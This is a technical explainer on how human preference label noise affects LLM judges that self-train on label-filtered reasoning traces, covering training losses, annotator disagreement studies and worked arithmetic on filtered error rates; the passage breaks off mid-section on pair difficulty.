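# How preference label noise compounds when judges self-train on label-filtered reasoning

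## How does a judge train on its own reasoning, and what do human labels decide?

A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate responses, reasons about them in writing, and then picks the better one. Researchers also call it a generative reward model, because it generates text and its choices often serve as the reward for training other models. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number and train the judge to reproduce them. Often the judge trains on its own reasoning. It writes out its reasoning about responses that people have already compared, a program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the human choice, and the judge trains on that. The retrained judge then repeats the process.

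Some human preference labels are mistakes, and others record one side of a disagreement between informed people. Machine learning researchers call both label noise. It affects any model that learns from human choices, but here it also affects which of the judge's own arguments it trains on. Each training cycle then starts from the results of the previous one.

### Pairs, labels and judges

The data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two candidate responses. A preference label records the human choice between the responses, usually as a single letter, A or B, but it can combine several people's judgments. For a set of about 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people to compare each pair independently. Each annotator chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better),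 or indicated that neither response was valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three grades closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. If four annotators gave 2, 1, 1 and −2, the team would discard the −2, round the average of the other three from 1.33 to 1, and record a slight preference for the second response. If a judge trains only on the letter B, its training data omits the fact that one of the four annotators preferred A.

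Other labels are produced in fewer steps. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), one annotator labeled each pair and another verified the result. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of Reddit stories, labeled by which story had more votes. A large judge trained on those votes then relabeled story pairs to train smaller judges, so the final labels are two steps away from any human reader.

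Judges now score models on benchmarks, supply rewards during training, and check or rank answers once a model is in use (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025). Label noise matters most when the judge supplies rewards, because its errors then shape another model. For its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a judge largely on human preference data. It then generated 16 responses to each prompt, had the judge compare each response with the next and the last with the first, and turned the scores into rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method but compares every pair of responses. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the model in training writes two new responses, the judge ranks them, and the ranking is used for the next update.

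### One round of the loop

A round of self-training runs as follows.

1. For each preference pair, the judge writes N reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the text before the verdict, and the verdict is the final choice between the two responses. Sampling involves some randomness, so traces on the same pair can end in opposite verdicts.
2. A program reads the verdict off the end of each trace, where the judge has put a letter in a fixed format.
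3. The program applies the label filter. It keeps a trace if the verdict matches the preference label and rejects it otherwise.
4. The developers retrain the judge on the traces that passed.
5. The retrained judge writes new traces, and the next round begins.

Step 3 checks only whether the judge's verdict letter matches the human label. The reasoning in a trace may run to several hundred words, but it doesn't affect whether the trace passes. When the label names the worse response, Step 3 keeps traces with the wrong verdict and rejects traces with the right one.

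The number of traces sampled per pair, N, is 15 in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), eight in Ye and colleagues, and four in Xu and colleagues. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one trace matches the label, which brings harder pairs into the training set, along with pairs whose label is wrong. The set also changes size from round to round. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues expect it to grow as the judge improves, since a better judge finds a match for more pairs. If some labels are wrong, though, growth can also mean that the judge has learned to agree with the mistakes.

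### From known answers to preference labels

Self-training on filtered reasoning began with problems that have known answers. In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve a language model's reasoning without thousands of human-written explanations. They used arithmetic, multiple-choice commonsense questions and school mathematics problems, with a few worked examples in the prompt. In each round, the current model wrote one line of reasoning and an answer for each question, taking the most probable word at each step. The filter kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The researchers then trained the original model afresh on that reasoning and used the newly trained model to write the next round's reasoning. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

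The method is based on the assumption that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that doesn't. Zelikman and colleagues note that the filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because failed attempts contribute nothing to the update.

Arithmetic determines the answer the filter uses for a sum, but the commonsense questions were already less clear-cut. In one, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options for where he might be include both an airport and a train station, and the answer key marks the train station as correct.

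Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the loop to judging by replacing the known answer with a preference label. They wanted to fit a judge to human preferences, but the labels in one of their two training sets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out. Ye and colleagues used a closely related procedure on roughly 220,000 human-labelled pairs in creative writing, mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues at Meta instead generate their labels with a model, which answers the user's request and then writes a good answer to a slightly different request. They label the second answer as worse. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), places self-trained judges between evaluation that relies on people and rewards that need no human evaluation.

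Xu and colleagues call automatic evaluation "inherently verifiable" because each training example comes with a label that a program can compare with the judge's verdict. But a matching verdict is right only if the label is right. With only two possible verdicts, a poor trace can also easily match by luck, a limit that Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged for binary decisions.

### How the judge learns from the traces

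Developers first have to decide how many matching traces to keep. Xu and colleagues keep one per pair, picked at random, and drop any pair with no match. *Self-Taught Evaluators* does the same. This gives every remaining pair equal weight. Keeping all the matches gives more weight to pairs on which the judge already tends to agree with the label.

The simplest way to retrain is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the judge more likely to reproduce the kept text. Mahan and colleagues minimise a loss of this form:

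$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,r,I)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,y_1,y_2) + \log \pi_\theta(I \mid x,y_1,y_2,r)\big]$$

x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the reasoning trace and I is the verdict. D is the set of examples that passed the filter, and 𝔼 is the average over that set. π_θ is the probability that the judge, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to a piece of text. The first logarithm applies to the reasoning, and the second applies to the verdict given that reasoning. The human label has no separate term because it was already used to select the traces in D.

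Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also uses the traces that the filter rejects. Each example sets a trace that matches the label against one that does not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_w, I_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w, I_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_l, I_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l, I_l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

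The letter c abbreviates the prompt and both responses. The subscript w marks the trace and verdict that match the label, and l marks those that do not. π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the judge, so each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of a trace. The number β scales those movements, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The average runs over the contrasting traces. The loss falls when the matching trace gains probability relative to the other. (Mahan and colleagues print the formula without the leading minus sign; Ye and colleagues include it, as minimisation requires.)

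A wrong label swaps w and l, so DPO lowers the probability of the sound trace relative to the faulty one. Supervised fine-tuning would only leave the sound trace out of the training data. There is still good reason to use DPO, because Ye and colleagues found imitation alone insufficient. They suggest that a judge that only imitates may learn the phrasing that correct judgments share without learning when each judgment applies. For example, "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be correct for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another.

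Reinforcement learning gives a trace a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of traces on one pair, subtracts the group's mean reward from each trace's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes traces with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, giving every word in a trace the same credit. In one test of a four-billion-parameter judge, Raychev and colleagues measured 83.2% agreement with their reference labels after GRPO and 60.7% after a STaR loop.

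*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a graded reward that penalises the distance between the judge's scores and the recorded ones, so a near miss is penalised less than a reversal. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a binary reward to train a judge of stories. Its reinforcement learning starts with the human-labelled pairs that an earlier filter had excluded because a teacher model's predictions were inconsistent or depended on the order of the stories. This choice matters for label noise because these pairs are plausibly harder or more disputed than average, and the human label alone determines which verdict is rewarded.

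### What carries over between rounds

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to begin a new round. "Resetting" retrains the original model on the latest traces, and "accumulating" continues from the last retrained model. STaR resets to avoid the overfitting caused by continued training of one model, and *Better, Faster* (2026) resets for the same reason. *Self-Taught Evaluators* also resets, while Mahan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues accumulate. With resetting, a bad habit can reach the next round only through the text of the traces, whereas with accumulation it also persists in the model's parameters.

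It also matters whether training reuses pairs. STaR returns to the same commonsense questions in every round, so a wrong answer in the key affects every round. Mahan and colleagues split their data into three parts and sample each pair once, and Xu and colleagues draw unseen examples for each batch. In both of these setups, a wrong label directly affects training only once, but the judge that learned from it writes all the later traces.

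Rationalisation deals with pairs where the judge's verdict differs from the label. Without it, a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore show the model the correct answer as a hint, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and store that reasoning without the hint, as if the model had answered unaided. In their commonsense experiments, this raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%.

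Mahan and colleagues test a version for judges in which the prompt asks the model to explain why the response labelled as preferred is better. Ye and colleagues hint at both possible verdicts, so that they get one trace that matches the label and one that doesn't, even when the judge's verdicts are unanimous. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) combines hinted and unhinted samples when fine-tuning a reward model from DeepSeek. Koh and colleagues switch rationalisation off for mathematics because it made results worse. When the label is wrong, the hint is wrong too, and the judge trains on an argument for the worse response that it might never have made without the hint.

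### One pair, eight traces

Mahan and colleagues give an example of a pair in which either response could be preferred. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B names sharks, whales and dolphins in a full sentence. Their trained judge chose A because the user had asked for two species, while an untrained judge chose B for its extra detail.

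Suppose a judge writes eight traces on this pair. In six, it notes that B names three species and chooses A. In the other two, it praises B's detail and chooses B. The human label determines which of these traces the judge trains on.

| Training method | If the label is A | If the label is B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, every match kept | Six traces for A | Two traces for B |
| Supervised, one match kept | One trace for A | One trace for B |
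| DPO, each trace used at most once | Two contrasts, each favouring A | Two contrasts, each favouring B |
| GRPO, standardised reward | +0.58 for each A trace, −1.73 for each B trace | +1.73 for each B trace, −0.58 for each A trace |

If the developers keep every matching trace, the judge's own majority still affects training, because label B adds only two traces where label A would have added six. Keeping one match per pair removes that difference. GRPO also removes it in terms of total upward weight. The mean reward is 0.75 under label A and 0.25 under label B, but the standard deviation is 0.43 in both cases, so the two B traces together receive as much upward weight under label B (about 3.5) as the six A traces would under label A.

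If all eight traces had chosen A, label B would have had no effect under any of these methods. The supervised filter would have kept no traces, DPO would have had no chosen trace to pair with a rejected one, and every reward in GRPO would have equalled the mean. Rationalisation removes this protection against a wrong label because it asks the judge for a trace that supports B.

Label B might come from an annotator who overlooked the word "two", or from one who noticed it but thought a fuller answer served the user better. The filter keeps the same two traces in either case. If the pair returns in the next round, the retrained judge may write three traces for B where it wrote two before, and all three will pass. Correct labels on other pairs reinforce close attention to what users ask for, which pushes the judge back towards A. Over many rounds, do the effects of the wrong labels build up,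 or do the correct labels outweigh them?

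## How often are human preference labels wrong or disputed?

Whether the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones depends partly on how many are wrong, which is hard to count because most preference pairs have no answer key. Researchers instead measure proxies for error: how often two people choose different responses, how often one person changes their mind, and how often a trained model's prediction differs from the recorded choice.

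### How often do annotators disagree with each other?

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking a significant preference, a slight preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators looked at each of about 12,000 pairs and rated the helpfulness of both responses from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

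In one analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, a pair counted as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The conflict was sharper in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

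The team also reported a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is the share of comparisons in which one annotator gave grade i and another gave grade j. E_ij is the share expected if both annotators kept their usual mix of grades but assigned them at random. Because the formula squares the distance between grades, a three-step gap counts nine times as much as a one-step gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MultiPref's kappa was 0.268 and HelpSteer2's was 0.389, so their annotators' squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of the chance level, respectively.

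These figures don't show how many labels are mistakes. If every pair had one right answer and each annotator independently missed it 10% of the time, 34% of pairs with four annotators would have at least one dissenting vote (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), close to the 39% in MultiPref. Finding out why annotators disagreed requires reading the pairs.

### What do they disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, which fall into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals, and errors in the responses. One pair can belong to several categories. Three of the authors then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement, which was moderate (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

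An underspecified prompt has more than one sensible reading. For example, when a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response describes itself as a database server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Underspecification was a factor in 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2.

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement, at 38% and 44%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person. The remaining style categories are format, complexity and taste. People also disagreed about refusals. When a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other offers a list.

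The researchers conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. The first claim is better supported than the second. Someone reading a pair of responses can find a difference that might have divided the annotators, but can't rule out that one of them misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Nearly any two responses differ in length, so a careless vote can easily look like a preference about verbosity.

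Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, were involved in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Multiplying these figures by the share of pairs on which annotators diverged gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These pairs are the most likely to contain a plain labeling mistake, where one annotator noticed the error and another didn't. The estimate leaves out pairs on which every annotator missed the same error, because those pairs show no disagreement.

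### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Asking people to repeat a comparison helps separate settled preferences from accidental choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than to the other response. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 79% for the overall rate.

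If the 68% figure is roughly right, it weakens the case that people disagree mostly because their tastes differ. Two people with identical tastes, each as changeable as these ten people, would also agree with each other only about 68% of the time.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used text similarity to find near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and counted a contradiction when the scores differed by at least 15 points.

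In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicates (19.9%) met that test, and the median annotator contradicted themselves on 56.4% of their own near-duplicates. The gap suggests that people who scored many near-duplicates were more consistent. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In PluriHarms, the overall rate was 35.7% (240 of 673) and the median annotator's rate was 36.7%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because four of the seven prompt pairs differ in meaning, so a careful annotator should score the two prompts differently. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

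Both datasets record scores, which can change without changing which response an annotator prefers. For example, an annotator who grows stricter over an afternoon may score both responses lower and still prefer the same one. But the results show that inconsistency can push labels in one direction. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

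### Why do published datasets report higher agreement?

The developers of preference datasets often report much higher agreement, partly because they calculate it after removing disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement before and after each round of filtering. Annotators could not choose a tie, and their raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three closest votes on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, steps it later repeated for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It rose to 0.878 after the team also excluded pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples.

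Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the later dataset. They say a large disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes the pair in both cases, so it discards contested pairs along with mistakes.

Filtering of this kind removes many doubtful labels, but the rise in kappa exaggerates the improvement, because dropping the most distant vote makes the remaining votes agree more even if all of them are guesses. Review can correct labels as well as remove them. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* (2024) had at least two people check each annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

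In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against a written criterion for each comparison, but the team still removed 15% of samples because the annotators reached no consensus. On 300 samples from *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% range that the paper uses for comparison.

### What do automated estimates of noise measure?

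Paying several people to label every pair is expensive, so some researchers estimate noise with software. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate noise in five datasets while developing SelectiveRM, a training method that leaves out suspect examples, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
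| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier that was not trained on it confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. Either the label or the prediction could be wrong.

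A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a share ε of labels are wrong, the classifier is right with probability q, and the two make mistakes independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = \varepsilon q + (1-\varepsilon)(1-q)$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a classifier that is right 95% of the time disagrees with 14% of all labels, and one that is right 70% of the time disagrees with 34%. If every label were correct, a classifier that is right 60% of the time would still disagree with 40%. Cleanlab counts only confident disagreements, so its totals are lower than these, but they also depend on the quality of the classifier. A classifier that has learned the annotators' bias will also miss some errors, because it will agree with the labels that the bias made wrong.

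Pan and colleagues also scored responses one at a time, so the low figures in the table don't directly estimate how often people choose the worse of two responses, which is what matters for a judge. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they split severity ratings into two classes, above the median or not, and the 1.44% is how often a classifier disagreed with a severity rating. They split the helpfulness and overall quality scores in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback the same way.

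Scoring one response at a time may also explain some of the high figures. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of examples in the table, which suggests that each response became a separate example. A poor response can be preferred because the alternative was worse, but a classifier that scores each response separately can't compare the two.

The share of examples Cleanlab flags in each dataset also doesn't match the training results. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that large reward models trained on HH-RLHF or HelpSteer scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. Cleanlab flagged a share of HH-RLHF about eleven times as large as the share it flagged of HelpSteer, yet the two datasets produced similarly weak models. In *When Data is the Algorithm*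 (2025), a separate reward model often disagreed with preferences derived from HelpSteer's average scores, although Cleanlab flagged few HelpSteer examples. Flags can help people decide which examples to check first, but the share flagged is a poor estimate of the share that are wrong.

### How does agreement convert to a flip rate?

The flip rate, ε, is the share of preference labels that name the worse response. Under strong assumptions, it follows from how often two annotators agree. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each annotator misses it with probability ε, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

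$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

If annotators are right more often than not, this gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

At 73% agreement, ε is about 0.16, and at 63% it is about 0.25. If the label is a majority vote of three annotators, it is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³.

| Agreement between two annotators | Flip rate with one annotator | Flip rate with a majority of three |
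|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 63% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.19 |

In the formula, *a* is the raw rate of agreement on a choice between two responses. Ties complicate this measure, and calculating agreement after filtering makes the flip rate look too low. A weighted kappa can't replace *a* because it also depends on how strongly people preferred each response.

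### Four kinds of unreliable label

Even with the right input, the conversion holds only for some kinds of unreliable label.

Adding annotators works best for random slips, such as a misread response or a wrong click. Slips are equally likely on any pair and don't lean in one direction, so additional annotators tend to outvote them. The inconsistent scores for "Hello" look like this kind of noise. But once a slip is in the dataset, the same error affects every round that uses the pair.

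Many labeling errors occur on hard pairs, a pattern researchers call instance-dependent noise. The ten people who repeated their comparisons changed their choices more often when their first preference had been slight. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this pattern by flipping labels more often when a reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

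For errors of this kind, the conversion underestimates the flip rate. Suppose annotators never err on 60% of pairs and err 40% of the time on the rest. The true flip rate is then 0.16. Two annotators agree on all the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, so they agree on 80.8% overall, and the formula converts this to a flip rate of 0.11. A majority vote also helps less than shown in the table, lowering the error rate on the hard pairs only from 40% to about 35%.

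Shared biases are harder to detect because they lead annotators to agree on the same wrong label. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, though individuals differ. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

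People may also favour responses that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much responses validated what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries.

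Much of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right, but it is more worrying when the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, annotators favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one. The bias therefore varies with the annotators and their instructions.

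Agreement rates can hide a shared bias. Suppose one pair in ten contains a feature that misleads every annotator into choosing the wrong label, and annotators err independently on 5% of the rest. They agree on 91.5% of all pairs, from which the formula gives a flip rate of 0.045, but the true rate is 0.145. Adding annotators won't reveal the difference.

Checking human preference labels against a known answer can reveal errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human choices in two simulated robot-control datasets with the tasks' actual reward and found that 60% and 55% of the choices contradicted it. Random guessing would produce about 50%, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure. People may have been judging the robot's movements by something other than the reward. Judging these movements is very different from comparing written responses,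 but the results show that human labels can be wrong more often than right.

The remaining kind of dispute is real disagreement, where informed people want different things and neither label is an error. Two to five votes are rarely enough to show this, because a two-to-one split could come from a slip or from an evenly divided public. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 response pairs for open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across all the options. Independent slips can't plausibly explain that, because if each of 25 people had a 10% chance of missing the right answer, ten or more would miss it on fewer than one pair in 10,000.

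An even split can mean that people were indifferent and picked at random, but checking this would require asking the same people again. It can also come from vague instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, and clearer instructions could remove the disagreement.

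When people want different things, the formula's result no longer measures error. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, and the formula returns 0.30, the size of the minority. Individual votes preserve this split, and Zhang and colleagues use them to train reward models that predict a spread of opinion. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead record how objective and how controversial each comparison is before anyone labels it, and give annotators different guidelines accordingly.

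## How much faulty reasoning gets through one round of filtering?

The share of faulty traces among those that pass the label filter in one round depends on the flip rate, the judge's accuracy and which matching traces the developers keep. A wrong label lets a faulty trace through only if the judge has written one that agrees with that label, and an accurate judge rarely does. A flip rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the traces that pass are faulty.

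The figures below are arithmetic, not measurements, except where a source is named. They rest on five assumptions:

- Every pair has one better response, which leaves out contested pairs.
- Each label names the worse response with probability ε, the same for every pair.
- Each trace ends in the right verdict with probability p, also the same for every pair, and traces on one pair are independent of each other.
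- The judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels.
- The program reads every verdict correctly.

A faulty trace here means one with the wrong verdict. Counting only these traces underestimates the amount of bad reasoning, because some traces reach the right verdict by unsound reasoning.

### Keeping every matching trace

A trace can pass the filter in two ways. Either the verdict and the label are both right, with probability (1 − ε)p, or both are wrong, with probability ε(1 − p). Two wrong choices always match, because there are only two responses to choose from. The share of passing traces with the wrong verdict is therefore

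$$c = \frac{\varepsilon(1-p)}{(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)}$$

Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time and 20% of labels are wrong. Out of 100 traces, the filter treats them like this:

| | Label is correct | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 60 kept | 15 rejected |
| Wrong verdict | 20 rejected | 5 kept |

Five of the 65 surviving traces are wrong, or 7.7%, compared with 25% before filtering. A noisy filter still cleans the data.

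Writing the result as odds shows why:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The odds that a label is wrong are 1 to 4, and the odds that a verdict is wrong are 1 to 3. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 12 that a verdict kept by the filter is wrong. Filtering lowers the share of wrong verdicts whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. The share that remains, c, is lower than the flip rate, ε, whenever the judge is right more than half the time, and equals it if the judge is guessing. Better labels and a better judge both reduce c, which fits the more general finding in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that training on filtered synthetic data usually improves with a better generator and a better verifier.

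Developers can't observe ε or p directly, but they can count how many traces pass. In the example, 65% do. Similarly, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang et al.) reports that its untrained judge agreed with HelpSteer2's human labels 65.5% of the time. But the same pass rate is consistent with very different shares of faulty reasoning among the traces that pass. If 20% of HelpSteer2's labels were wrong, the judge's accuracy would be 76% and 7.4% of the passing traces would be faulty. If only 5% were wrong, its accuracy would be 67% and the faulty share would be 2.5%.

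### Keeping one match per pair

Many developers keep a single matching trace per pair, chosen at random. A correctly labelled pair then supplies a trace if at least one of N samples has the right verdict, and a mislabelled pair supplies one if at least one has the wrong verdict. The faulty share becomes

$$c_N = \frac{\varepsilon(1-p^N)}{\varepsilon(1-p^N) + (1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

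With N = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula and again gives 7.7%. The result rises to 14.6% with four samples and 19.8% with 15, the number of samples Wang and colleagues use. A judge that is right 75% of the time has only about a 1 in 75 chance of getting all 15 verdicts right, so nearly every mislabelled pair ends up with a trace that supports its label.

The difference comes from the judge's own votes, which count for little when every pair supplies at most one trace.

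With repeated sampling, models can produce a matching reasoning trace for most labels. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. Its first verdict matched the label on 78.0% of 7,191 training examples. They then sampled 32 more traces for each failure and found a match for 78.8% of those failures. After adding traces from a larger model, they had matches for 96.5% of all examples, and kept one for each. Any wrong labels among those examples had many chances to be matched, even though there were three possible verdicts instead of two.

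*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a similar problem in programming. A model writes solutions until one passes a limited set of tests, and a fuller set then checks whether it works. Weaker models' passing solutions were more often wrong, as the formula would predict for a lower p. Problems that needed more attempts also tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. The researchers warn that training sets built by this kind of sampling can include mislabelled examples.

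### Rationalisation, DPO and GRPO

With rationalisation, the judge's own votes no longer affect which labels get through. If developers show the judge every label and it always argues for the labelled response, every pair supplies one trace and the faulty share is exactly ε, or 20% in the example. The share is the same if they use rationalisation only where the judge's single unaided trace failed to match the label, because every pair still ends up with one trace that supports its label.

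Whether the judge follows the label depends partly on the prompt. Mahan and colleagues removed the instruction to output a final verdict when they asked the model to explain the labelled choice. If the prompt leaves the choice open, the judge can still reject the label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models saw misleading labels while comparing two candidates, and under the basic prompt they followed the label in 75% to 100% of cases. If a judge followed 75% of wrong labels and all correct ones, and a filter removed the cases where it rejected the label, the share of faulty reasoning would fall from 20% to 15.8%.

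DPO needs at least one matching and one non-matching trace on the same pair. The probability of getting both from N samples is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change this, so a wrong label doesn't affect a pair's chance of producing a contrast. The share of contrasts that favour the wrong verdict is therefore exactly ε, however accurate the judge is and however many traces it writes. A more accurate judge produces fewer contrasts of both kinds, in the same proportion.

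GRPO has the same symmetry. If k of the N traces in a group match the label, their combined upward weight is √(k(N − k)), which stays the same if the label flips and the other N − k traces match instead. If accuracy is uniform, a share ε of all upward weight goes to wrong verdicts.

### What changes when some pairs are harder?

Real pairs differ in difficulty, and errors tend to be concentrated in the hard ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that an automatic checker working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Examples also varied in the contract experiment. If every example had the same 78% chance of a match, 32 extra attempts would practically never all fail, but all 32 failed on 336 of 1,584 examples. Those examples could be hard, mislabelled or both.

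Suppose 80% of pairs are easy, and that the judge is right on 95% of them and 5% of their labels are flipped. The other 20% are hard, and the judge is right on 55% of them and 35% of their labels are flipped. The other assumptions still hold within each group. Overall, 11% of labels are wrong and the judge is right 87% of the time.

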